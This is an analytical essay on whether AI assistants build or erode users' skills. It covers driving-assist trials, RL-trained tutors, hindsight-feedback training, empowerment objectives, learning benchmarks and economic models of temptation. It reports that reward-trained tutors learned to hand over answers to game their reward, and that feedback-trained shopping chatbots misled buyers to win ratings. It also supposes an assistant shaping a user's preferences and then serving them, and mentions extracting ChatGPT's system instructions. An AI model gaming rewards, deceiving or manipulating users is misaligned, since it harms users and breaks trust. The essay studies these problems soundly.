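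The unaided students were only beginning to land successfully at 300 episodes, so the result shows faster learning but not who would be better in the end. The simulation also leaves out the problem that people can mistake the machine's action for their own when the two are blended. A simulated student can't make this mistake, because the algorithm as written records the action the lander performed in the student's experience. Even so, raising $\alpha$ above 0.1 worsened unassisted performance, presumably because heavier help kept the students away from states they would later reach alone.

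### Sixty people in a driving simulator

The human trials used two tasks, a lap of a two-mile race track and parallel parking. Thirty people, mostly university students, took part in each, with ten in each of three conditions: Proximal State Nudging (PSN in the table), blending with $\alpha$ at 0.8, and practice without help. Srivastava and colleagues measured learning as the change in unassisted performance from before to after practice.

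| | Racing | Parking |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted trials before | 2 | 2 |
| Practice trials | 2 | 4 |
| Unassisted trials after | 2 | 2 from a familiar angle, 2 from a new one |
| Learning, PSN against blending | Better on all three measures, significantly only on lap time (about 5 times the gain) | Better, but clearly so mainly from the new angle (over 7 times the gain) |
| Learning, PSN against self-practice | Significantly better on smoothness and closeness to an expert's path; significantly worse on lap time | Better, but clearly so mainly from the new angle |
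| Collisions during practice | PSN and blending both had under half as many as self-practice | PSN had under 60% as many as self-practice; blending had significantly fewer still |

The paper's headline result, a gain in skill up to seven times that from blending, comes from parking at angles people had not practiced. This is arguably the more interesting test, since a skill that works from only one angle is of little use. But a ratio of two gains is unstable when the smaller one is close to zero. For example, if blending improved parking time by one second and the new method by seven, a half-second change in blending's gain would move the ratio from 7 to about 5 or to 14.

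Drivers who practiced alone did better on lap time, which participants had been instructed to minimize. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these drivers focused too much on lap time and neglected smooth control. They may be right, although lap time is arguably what matters in racing. In the Z-COACH study, by contrast, students who received help had improved their lap times more than those who practiced alone. About 15 students in each group practiced for five minutes. Those whose machine handled all but one control cut their laps by 29 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for those practicing alone. The helped students also saw on the interface which skill to work on, so some of their advantage may have come from that advice.

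One of those students found the practice difficult and didn't feel any better at driving during it, but was sure afterward that they had improved. An assistant trained on ratings collected during practice would learn to avoid that kind of help.

Compared with blending, Proximal State Nudging both takes people to different states and is designed to give less help in some of them. Neither task included blending at a lower $\alpha$, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gain came from choosing good states and how much from giving less help. In the parking task, the task reward was also constant, so planning reduced to just choosing the most learnable of eight positions from which to begin the parking maneuver.

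The learnability estimates came from other novices and stayed fixed throughout the roughly hour-long session, so the system responded to a driver's position and speed on the race track but not to her progress. The trials therefore tested a zone of proximal development for the average beginner, and only the simulations tested the updating in step 5.

Everyone took the final test in the same session as the practice, so the trials don't show whether the gains lasted until the next day. Srivastava and colleagues name longer studies of retention as a next step. In their title, they present the method as a way to reduce skill atrophy, but the participants were learning these tasks, so the trials didn't test whether it would keep an experienced driver or pilot from losing a skill.

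### From steering to writing and coding

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to AI-assisted coding, where the assistant can vary how much it writes, from a single token (a word or fragment of one) to a line or a whole function. They haven't built such a system. The taper would probably carry over most easily. An assistant could write the parts of a program that its user has mastered and leave her the part she is close to managing, with a hint if she gets stuck. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study seemed to learn from fixing their own errors, which is some reason to expect this to work.

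Hidden corrections should be less of a problem in programming than in the steering example, because a programmer can see which lines the assistant wrote. The learner couldn't separate her own steering from the assistant's. The programmer may still overestimate how well she understands the code.

The measure of learnability would need the most revision. A machine that shares the steering with a driver can't correct every badly taken corner, but a good coding assistant may complete nearly every task its user brings. If it always succeeds, and she succeeds alone with probability $p$, the gap between her assisted and unaided success is $1-p$. Learnability is then highest for programs she has no chance of writing alone, so the measure only ranks tasks by difficulty. Multiplying by her unaided success, as before, gives $p(1-p)$, which is highest for tasks she would get right half the time. That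 sounds closer to what Vygotsky had in mind, though the figure of one half comes from the formula rather than from evidence about programmers.

The assistant would also have less freedom to choose what its user practices on. A car can take a bend slightly wide and still reach its destination, but a programmer with a deadline needs a particular program, and an assistant that steered her toward a more instructive one would get in her way. It could choose only which parts of her task to leave to her.

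Estimating $p$ requires a record of what she does without help. The driving researchers could ask novices for unassisted laps and score them in minutes. Users of an office assistant would have to be willing to do some of their real work alone, and writing would also need a score as easy to agree on as a lap time.

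## Training language models for what the user can do afterwards

Most assistants that write code, draft emails or translate are language models, and developers shape much of their behavior by training them on ratings. In principle, developers could train such a model to account for the user's later skill, much as the driving researchers' planner did. But the ratings they usually collect don't contain the information needed for this.

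In the common form of RLHF, the reward model $r$ learns from raters' choices between two replies, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$. Developers fit it so that

$$P(\text{rater picks } y_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Suppose raters prefer a full translation of a French email to hints 80% of the time. The translation's reward is then higher than the hints' reward by ln 4, or about 1.39. The ratings don't measure the reader's skill a month later, so collecting more of them would only estimate the same gap more precisely. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, makes the same point about dependency and autonomy, which developers can observe only across many decisions and sessions.

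A developer could ask raters to favor replies that teach, but the reward would then reflect raters' beliefs about which replies teach. Those beliefs may be wrong, as they would have been for anyone judging by practice scores in the Turkish mathematics experiment. Researchers have therefore tried other signals: the learner's success after the conversation, a judgment made once the consequences are known, and a measure of how much the user can accomplish through their own actions.

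### Rewarding a tutor for the student's later answers

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor a simulated mathematics student, which was itself a language model. They used problems that the student solved alone between 1% and 60% of the time, 10,000 for training and 500 for testing. For each training problem, the tutor and student held eight separate conversations of up to 16 turns. After each one, the student tried the problem several times, and a judge model checked whether the tutor had been helpful and had avoided giving the solution away. The reward for the whole conversation was

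$$r=r_{\text{sol}}+\lambda\,(r_{\text{ped}}-1).$$

Here $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of the student's final attempts that are correct, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if all the judge's verdicts are favorable and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for a conversation that the judge rejects. Training makes the tutor's messages in higher-reward conversations more likely. Suppose giving away the answer leads to 90% correct attempts and a rejection, while giving hints leads to 50% correct attempts and no rejection. The reward is $0.9-\lambda$ for giving away the answer and 0.5 for giving hints, so hints get the higher reward when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4.

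| Tutor | Gain in the student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, $\lambda=0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, $\lambda=0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, $\lambda=0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, $\lambda=1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a specialized tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

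With no penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine conversations out of ten. This was the best way to raise the reward, because the student makes its final attempts after the tutoring ends but with the whole conversation still in view. The first term therefore doesn't measure unassisted performance. Only the second term keeps the tutor from handing over answers, and that term is the judge's opinion of what good teaching looks like, similar to the opinion of a rater told to favor teaching. The method's main advance over single ratings is that it scores a whole conversation, so the tutor can learn to give a hint that helps the student several messages later.

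Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that a true measure of learning would be a delayed test on new problems, and that they have not validated their tutor with real students. Trials of other tutors with real students give reason for caution, since gains in practice did not always carry over to the exam.

### Whether simulated students learn and forget

Delaying the test would not help with this simulated student. Its weights stay fixed during the conversation, so it has access to everything that was said while the text is in its context. Once the researchers remove the text, its expected solve rate returns to exactly what it was at the start. People forget gradually, and how much they retain depends on how they practiced. A reward that counts later skill needs a simulated student whose memory works somewhat like that, but *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the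 field, lists memory and misconceptions among the things current models do not reproduce well.

Beginners are hard to simulate, too. A model prompted to act like a novice still has all its knowledge, and researchers have seen these simulated students drift toward expert answers as a conversation goes on. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid this drift by removing knowledge from the model and then letting it relearn.

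In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how far simulated students differ from real ones. They took about 1,900 online conversations between tutors and middle-school pupils, gave a model each conversation up to some point, and compared its next message with what the pupil actually wrote. With one prompt, taken with few changes from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 made the same kind of move as the pupil (such as giving an answer) 50% of the time. When the pupil made a mistake, the model made the same mistake only 2% of the time. Small models trained on real pupils' messages matched the kind of move up to 68% of the time and the mistake at most 8% of the time, but they were no better than the prompted model at matching whether the pupil was right or wrong.

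An exact match is a harsh standard, since the same pupil might make a different mistake on another day. But a tutor trained with simulated students who rarely make the usual mistakes gets little practice at recognizing them. *StudentSim* (2026) concludes that when a prompted model plays the student, the reward is only as well grounded as the model's ability to stay in character. It contrasts prompted models with simulators trained on real students' behavior. *PEARL* (2026) trains Socratic tutors, which teach by asking questions, with a simulator that separates what a student understands from what the student decides to do. That separation seems useful here, because a student who understands a step may still ask for the answer.

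A user simulator that imitated single messages better would still not capture how users change over time. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulator's validity depends on specifying the learner's state and the rules by which it changes. Someone would therefore have to write down a rule for how skill changes, as Huang and Vishnoi did, and check it against changes in people's skill over weeks.

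### Feedback after the consequences

A rater who has just finished a conversation must guess how things will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution. The assistant tells her that a certain model has it, and she rates the assistant highly, but the television arrives without it. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for feedback.

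Let $s$ be the state of the world after the conversation, $\theta$ the person's preferences, and $U(s;\theta)$ the value she can expect from what she then does. Immediate and hindsight feedback estimate different averages:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s;\theta)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}\,[U(s;\theta)].$$

In the first, $b$ is what the person believes after talking to the assistant, so the assistant can raise the score by making her too optimistic. In the second, $w$ is the prediction of a separate world model, which the assistant's claims don't affect. The assistant can still influence what she chooses to do, but the simulation shows the result of her choice.

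Liang and colleagues tested hindsight feedback on chatbots that help people choose products, restaurants and courses. A larger language model played the customers, simulated what happened to them and compared pairs of conversations, which gave 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In the shopping task, the customer's true utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if her purchase failed to meet her requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest product that met her requirement divided by the price she paid. Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered true utility below zero, while training on hindsight feedback raised both.

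They then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding, and buyers learned whether the item met the requirement before everyone gave a second rating:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

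The two chatbots' first ratings are almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the second. The simulated outcomes used in training carried over to real shoppers, which is better evidence than there is so far for any of the simulated tutors.

Both formulas use the same $\theta$, though, and the experiment was designed to keep it fixed. The researchers assigned each shopper a requirement, such as 8K, and learning that the television lacked 8K would not change that requirement. There was also no real delay between the two ratings.

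Suppose we apply the method to the office worker's French by simulating a year of translated emails and then asking her to rate the assistant. She will probably give a low rating if the simulation includes the meeting in Lyon and the world model has a rule by which her French decays. Without that rule, she will see only a year of accurate translations. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model gives the assistant no incentive to deceive, since the assistant's claims don't affect the simulated outcome. This answers the problem of false promises well, but her rating still can't reflect a consequence that the simulation omits.

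The worker's preferences may also have changed over the year. If she has stopped caring about French, her later self will approve of the translations, just as Bob approves once he is a conspiracy theorist. Feedback after a real delay then works like final reward and has the same fault. With simulation, developers can instead show the imagined year to the worker as she is today. But this scores the future by her initial preferences, which brings back the risk of lock-in and the problem of Derek, who admired a life he would have hated. For a skill like reading French, where people usually agree over time on what counts as doing well, the present self seems the better judge. For changes in taste or belief, a developer could collect judgments from both the present and later selves and treat a large disagreement as a reason to investigate.

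### Training for empowerment

Both of those methods need someone or something to judge an outcome. Empowerment is an attempt to avoid this by measuring how much a person's actions can affect what follows, whatever she wants. Its standard definition, due to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005, is

$$\mathcal{C}=\max_{p(a)}\,I(a;\,s'\mid s).$$

Here $a$ is a sequence of actions taken from state $s$, $s'$ is the state they lead to, and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that $a$ gives about $s'$. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose her actions. Someone facing four doors to four different rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, but she has none if all four doors open onto the same room.

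*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. It uses a variant called effective empowerment, which takes the person's behavior as it is instead of maximizing over it. For a programmer about to write the next token, effective empowerment is the mutual information between that token and the program that eventually results. This can't exceed the token's entropy, which measures how hard the token is to predict. A programmer who is typing something predictable therefore has little empowerment at that moment, so the assistant should write that part and stop where she has a decision to make.

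The training rule takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point, and teaches the assistant to suggest the next $i$ tokens, where $i$ is the largest number for which

$$-\log_2\hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid\text{text so far})<\eta.$$

A language model $\hat\pi$ supplies the probabilities, and $\eta$ is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5. Their running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.46. With $\eta=0.32$, the product must stay above about 0.80, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and stop. With $\eta=4$, the product can fall to about 0.06, so the assistant learns to make longer suggestions.

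The training data were another language model's attempts at 4,138 competition problems, and the method needed no ratings. On 554 new problems with a simulated programmer, the method more than doubled the success rate of the strongest alternative for one of the assistants tested. Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people, who worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained for empowerment with $\eta=4$, and the other was the untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

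| | Trained for empowerment | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 people preferred this assistant, which is unlikely to be chance but leaves the true share quite uncertain. These results show that people like an assistant that interrupts less and guesses better, but not that it left anyone more capable, because people worked unaided only at the start and there was no later unaided period to compare.

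The method also can't account for skill. Its state includes the text of the program but not what the programmer knows, and its objective depends only on the next token she writes. Whether a line is predictable also depends on the language model. A line the model predicts easily may be exactly what a beginner needs to work out, as it was for the programmers learning Trio. The rule probably leaves the right parts to an expert who has written the same loop many times.

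A version that looked further ahead could still reward lost skill, depending on whether the calculation includes the assistant. Suppose the office worker can reliably write 16 different kinds of French letter alone and 64 with an assistant. A year later, the assistant is better and she has had little practice:

| | With the assistant | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 64 letters (6 bits) | 16 letters (4 bits) |
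| A year later | 256 letters (8 bits) | 4 letters (2 bits) |

Her empowerment with the assistant has risen by 2 bits, while her ability to write letters alone has fallen to a quarter of what it was. Allowing for outages may not change the result. If the assistant is unavailable for a share $q$ of the time, her average empowerment changes by $2(1-q)-2q=2-4q$ bits, which is a gain unless $q$ is at least one half. To protect her skill, the designer has to calculate the second column separately and give it a weight, which is the same choice as setting $w$ in the earlier example.

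*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) raises other objections to the standard measure. The measure ignores people's limited rationality, so all 256 letters count even if the worker would never think to ask for most of them. It also ignores whether people reach their goals and how to weigh one person's empowerment against another's. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes measuring a person's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. This is closer to what most people mean by power, but it would give the same result as the standard measure for the French letters if the calculation assumed that the assistant was always there.

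### How current assistants score

Two recent benchmarks test whether assistants behave in ways that should support a user's abilities. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests 25 models on 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviors, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. In the learning tests, a user asks for guidance on a question, usually for a course, and asks not to be told the answer. Another model scores the reply, starting from 10 and deducting 7 points if the reply states the answer.

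The average score for learning was 33.5%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 62.0%, and GPT-5 was the best of OpenAI's models, at 42.9%. A typical reply explained the method step by step and then gave the answer. Since the user had asked for the opposite, the low scores partly reflect a failure to follow instructions. They don't measure what the models do when a user says nothing about learning, which is surely more common.

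Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten newer models, among them Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in conversations of up to six turns. Some of their 809 measures check whether a helpful behavior is present, such as guiding a student's own reasoning, and others check whether a harmful one is absent, such as doing a student's work without teaching her anything. "Learning and skill development" had the lowest score of all 14 subareas on both kinds:

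| | All areas | Learning and skill development |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful behavior present | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Harmful behavior absent | 53.1% | 16.3% |

In one case, models did the data analysis and interpretation for a simulated university student who was writing a psychology paper. Models also supported independent reasoning less often when the simulated user was a teenager.

The simulated users had instructions to persist and to change tactics when a model resisted, and reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they sampled. The 16.3% therefore doesn't mean that five out of six ordinary conversations go wrong. The learning scores are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 35% to 57% for helpful behavior and 9% to 24% for avoiding harm. Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83% of the cases they reviewed. The scores can't be compared with those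 of HumanAgencyBench, so we can't use them to judge whether models have improved since 2025.

Neither benchmark measures users' skill. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) says that a long-term evaluation should test whether repeated support leaves a person more, equally or less able to act independently. A benchmark that scores replies can only check for behavior that researchers expect to help. Sturgeon and colleagues ask developers not to use their scores as a training target. The simulated tutors suggest why, since a model can learn to satisfy a judge without anyone learning mathematics.

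### What a learning mode changes

In July 2025, OpenAI introduced study mode, in which ChatGPT guides students with questions and hints. Claude has a similar Learning Mode, according to The Decoder. Study mode runs on system instructions, text that the model reads before the user's message. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) tried several ways of getting ChatGPT to reveal these instructions, received the same text each time, and concluded that it was probably genuine.

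A language model with trained parameters $\phi$ draws its reply $y$ to a message $x$ from a distribution $\pi_\phi(y\mid c,x)$, where $c$ is the instructions. A learning mode changes $c$, while training for later success, hindsight judgments or empowerment changes $\phi$. OpenAI chose instructions because it could revise them quickly in response to students' feedback, and accepted some inconsistent behavior and mistakes.

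Instructions don't always override what a model has learned to do. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a tutor, still gave away the solution in about a third of its conversations with the simulated student. The tutors that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with little or no penalty often stated answers even when the prompt told them not to. Training can make teaching more dependable, but a model that always taught would annoy someone who only wants an email translated, so it would still need a way to detect when the user wants to be taught.

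When OpenAI launched study mode, it said it planned to train the mode's behavior into its main models. That would change $\phi$, but if the reward came from judging whether replies looked like good teaching, the reward would still not depend on what students could do later.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomized study with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. Those with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than the control group. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time. The control group used Google Search and YouTube with AI summaries turned off, so the study can't show whether study mode teaches better than ChatGPT without study mode's special instructions. OpenAI was still analyzing the data when it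 published these results.

The company is also building a set of measurements that track the same learners over time, and is testing it with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. It wants to use the results to evaluate and improve its models. This could change the training objective by making the learner's progress part of the reward. Much would depend on which measurements the reward included. Several come from automated grading of students' conversations with ChatGPT, so they only measure how students perform with help. Exam scores, which schools can add where they have them, would be a better guide to what students can do alone.

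For now, the instructions apply only while the student leaves study mode on. Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) notes that she can switch it off at any point in a conversation, so she can do so when she finds a question hard.

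## When a user wants to stay capable but is tempted by help

A student turns on study mode on Sunday because she wants to learn to solve calculus problems by herself. On Monday, stuck on the fourth problem, she turns it off and asks for the answer. Unlike Alice or Bob, she may not have changed her preferences. She may still want to learn as much as she did on Sunday, but also badly want the answer for the next five minutes. If the assistant infers what she wants by counting requests, it will conclude that she prefers answers.

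### Wanting to be moved by a wish

The usual vocabulary for this conflict comes from Frankfurt (1971), *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. A person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will.

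One of his examples is a man who wants to be motivated by the desire to concentrate on his work. This man must already want to concentrate, but on a bad afternoon a different desire moves him. The student is in the same position. She wants the answer, but she also wants to work it out, and she wants this second desire to be the one that moves her. When she asks for the answer, she acts on the first desire, against her own volition.

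Some second-order desires are weaker, in that the person wants to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take it. Similarly, someone may say "I wish I wanted to learn French" without wanting to be held to it. An assistant that responded by withholding translations would have misunderstood him.

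Frankfurt also compares three addicts who take the same drug but feel differently about their addiction. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Three users of a translation tool could send identical requests but differ in the same way. Frankfurt adds that adults can be wanton about some of their desires, and this is probably the usual case when people use an assistant. For example, a worker with 40 emails to answer has no view about which of her desires should prevail for each one.

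Cosmos Institute's *The Last Temptation of Claude* lists three conditions for acting against one's better judgment. The person must believe that some alternative is better, she must know at the time or soon afterward that she has fallen short, and there must be a struggle. The first two can leave traces that could help an assistant recognize an unwilling user, such as a goal she stated earlier or regret she expresses later, but the struggle usually leaves no trace.

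### Why the higher wish doesn't win automatically

When the two conflict, the assistant needs a reason to follow the second-order wish beyond the fact that it is second-order. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, gave what became the standard objection to giving such wishes automatic priority. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict adds competing desires without giving any of them special standing. The student might want to be moved by her desire to learn, and also want to stop being someone who treats every evening as a test of character. Both wishes are second-order, so their level can't decide between them. She might also not care which of them wins, and would then be a wanton one level up.

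Frankfurt anticipated part of this. He held that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one first-order desire, after which no question about higher orders remains. Watson replied that stopping there is arbitrary, unless the commitment is what matters, in which case the orders of desire explain little. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt later explained that a decisive commitment is one made without reservation, when the person sees no reason to deliberate further. That seems a fair account of when people stop deliberating, but it is less clear that it gives the commitment any authority over a request made the next day.

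Watson's own proposal distinguishes what a person wants from what she values. Her values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as part of a good and defensible life. People usually reach them by asking which course of action is worth pursuing, without examining their desires. This suggests that an assistant could ask the worker whether reading her French email herself is worth ten extra minutes a day. She can probably answer that more easily than a question about which desires she would like to have.

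When the assistant asks also matters. Watson points out that some desires temporarily affect a person's judgment, so that she sincerely thinks what she desires is worthwhile, but only while she has the desire. At eleven on Monday night, the student may sincerely say that nobody needs to do calculus by hand.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes other accounts of what speaks for a person, based on her long-term plans, what she stably cares about, or her ability to respond to reasons. These accounts will often agree, but the first two can conflict for a student who plans to pass the exam and never open the textbook again, yet admires people who understand mathematics. Her plans favor whatever raises her grade, even though what she values may favor slower work.

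An objection about manipulation is more worrying for AI. On Frankfurt's account the origin of a second-order desire doesn't matter, so a hypnotist could implant one and the victim would still count as autonomous. An assistant could do something similar without hypnosis, by praising convenience or self-reliance over a year of conversations and then obeying the desire it had helped to form. The office worker who ends the year glad to depend on translations would be Frankfurt's willing addict, and on Frankfurt's account nothing would be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a repair by John Christman, who makes autonomy depend partly on how the person came to have the desire. Induced preference shifts are therefore a problem for second-order desires too, and a no-assistance baseline is at least as hard to estimate for them.

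Second-order wishes seem best treated as evidence. One that a person states calmly, repeats over months and held before she met the assistant should count for more than a single request. (Whether it may bind her after she has really changed her mind is a question about paternalism.)

### The cost of help that nobody uses

The student's difficulty may start before she gives in. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) build a model in which the mere availability of AI can leave a person worse off.

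A junior researcher chooses a project in each period. A short project pays 1 immediately if it succeeds. A long project pays nothing now and a larger amount in the next period, worth $G$ after discounting. She begins with low skill (economists call it human capital), and succeeds with probability $p_N$ alone or $p_A$ with AI, where $p_A$ is higher. If she works alone, she can move to high skill in the next period, and from then on she always succeeds. If she hands the project to the AI, her skill stays low. Her payoff for a period is

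$$u_t=r_t-\alpha(\tau-r_t)^2+\delta r_{t+1}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate payoff she expects from her choice, $r_{t+1}$ is the payoff it brings in the next period, and $\delta$ is the discount factor. The best immediate payoff available to her is $\tau$. The middle term is the cost of resisting it, and $\alpha$ measures how hard she finds self-control. The gap between $\tau$ and $r_t$ is squared, so the cost is convex, and each further unit of immediate payoff she gives up adds more to it than the one before.

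The formulas are Fudenberg and Levine's, but the numbers in what follows are invented to show how they work. Let $G$ be 1.5, $p_N$ 0.4, $p_A$ 0.8 and $\alpha$ 0.5:

| Situation | Short project | Long project |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill, no AI available | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Low skill, AI available but unused | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Low skill, AI does the project | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| High skill | 1.00 | 1.00 |

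Without AI, the best immediate payoff is 0.4, from the short project. Choosing the long project means forgoing all of it, which subtracts $0.5\times0.4^2=0.08$ from the long project's value of 0.6. That leaves 0.52, so the long project is the better choice.

When AI becomes available, the best immediate payoff rises to 0.8, whether or not she uses it. The short project done alone falls 0.4 short of that, which carries a self-control penalty of 0.08. The long project falls 0.8 short, with a penalty of 0.32. Both are worth less than they were before AI, but the long project's value has dropped three times as much, and the short one is now worth more (0.32 versus 0.28). If she works alone, the availability of AI will therefore make her switch from the long project to the short one, even though she doesn't use it.

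This result depends on the cost growing with the square of the gap. If the cost were proportional to the gap, the arrival of AI would lower the value of both projects by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. Fudenberg and Levine make this point. I know of no way to infer the shape of the cost from the table, so someone would have to measure it in people.

### Who would be better off without the option

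Whether she uses the AI depends on her patience. Using it brings 0.88 in every period. Working alone brings 0.32 once and 1 in every period after that. If we hold $G$ at 1.5, she works alone only when her discount factor is above about 0.82. The next table compares her average payoff per period, with later periods discounted, in a world with AI and a world without it:

| Discount factor | No AI available | AI available | What she does when AI is available |
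|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.880 | Hands the long project to the AI |
| 0.8 | 0.904 | 0.880 | Hands the long project to the AI |
| 0.9 | 0.952 | 0.932 | Does the short project alone, then becomes skilled |

The impatient researcher in the first row is better off with AI. The one in the second row uses AI because that is her best choice once it is available, but she would be better off if she couldn't use it. She is the model's closest match to the student who asks for the answer and wishes she hadn't been able to. The researcher in the last row resists using AI, but having to resist makes her worse off.

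If self-control took no effort, she would work alone at any discount factor above about 0.67, and having AI available could never make her worse off. Temptation therefore leads people with discount factors between 0.67 and 0.82 to delegate when they would otherwise have learned.

### Four effects on learning

Fudenberg and Levine name four ways in which the arrival of AI can change what the researcher does. With success rates of 0.4 and 0.8 throughout, these values produce each of them:

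| Effect | $G$ | $\alpha$ | Discount factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blowing off | 1.5 | 0.5 | Below 0.82 | Long project alone, then skilled | AI does the long project; she stays unskilled |
| Discouragement | 1.5 | 1 | Below 0.74 | Long project alone, then skilled | AI does the short project; she stays unskilled |
| Reversal | 1.5 | 0.5 | Above 0.82 | Long project alone, then skilled | Short project alone, then skilled |
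| Encouragement | 4 | 3.6 | Above 0.91 | Long project alone, stays unskilled | Short project alone, then skilled |

In blowing off, she keeps her ambitions but gives up the learning. In discouragement, she gives up both, because self-control is harder for her and the AI makes quick results very easy to get. In reversal, she gives up the long project but keeps her skill, at least in the basic model, where she learns enough from any work she does alone. If she learned less from short projects than from long ones, reversal would slow her learning as well.

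Encouragement is the unusual case, because AI leads the researcher to acquire a skill she would otherwise avoid. She avoids it because skill makes short projects more tempting. An expert succeeds at every short project, so turning one down to work on something longer means giving up a certain payoff of 1. With $\alpha$ at 3.6, a long project is worth only 0.4 to her once she is skilled, so she would settle for short ones, which are worth 1. An unskilled researcher without AI gives up only 0.4 by turning down a short project, and her long project is worth 1.024. She therefore stays unskilled, because 1.024 is slightly more than the 1 she would get with the skill.

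AI spoils this arrangement by raising the temptation she faces while unskilled. The best she can then get without becoming skilled is 0.896, by having the AI do the long project. Becoming skilled now looks better, so a patient researcher puts up with one bad period and learns. She ends up more capable but worse off than before AI arrived. With these success rates and a $G$ of 4, this can happen only in a narrow range of $\alpha$, between about 3.44 and 3.75, even for someone almost perfectly patient.

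A developer would count encouragement as a success if they measured only skill, but would approve of blowing off at a discount factor of 0.5 if they measured only the researcher's own payoff. Nothing in the model suggests that the two measures will agree.

Fudenberg and Levine also study a more general version in which skill can fade and AI can teach. In one example, AI succeeds nine times as often as an unskilled person, and using it leads to high skill 99% of the time, so a user should use it however patient she is. In another, a researcher who works alone has an even chance of being skilled in the next period, whatever her skill today. Working alone, she succeeds 40% of the time when unskilled and always when skilled, which averages at most 70%. With AI she succeeds 80% of the time, so she does better to delegate forever, even without temptation. The case for resisting help therefore depends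 on the skill lasting and on the help not teaching it. Fudenberg and Levine note that their basic model doesn't distinguish between forms of AI, so it can't capture the better results of a well-designed tutor.

They also assume that AI is no use to someone who is already skilled, which is a strong assumption for a translator or a programmer in 2026. If it is wrong, users will still be tempted by AI help after they have learned the skill.

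### Limits set in advance

Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access, under which people would get AI only after acquiring the basic skill. A user could set up the same restriction for herself, which economists would call a commitment device because it makes an option harder for her later self to choose. At a discount factor of 0.8, the researcher would accept a lock on the AI and would need the lock for only one period.

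In the model, the student is worse off because the answer is within reach, so a lock she can lift instantly does little good. Study mode is such a lock. It may still help people who only need a reminder, but the student on Monday knows she can get the answer in one click. A delay would help more. If switching study mode off took effect the next morning, the answer would no longer be an immediate reward, but she could still get it if she really wanted it.

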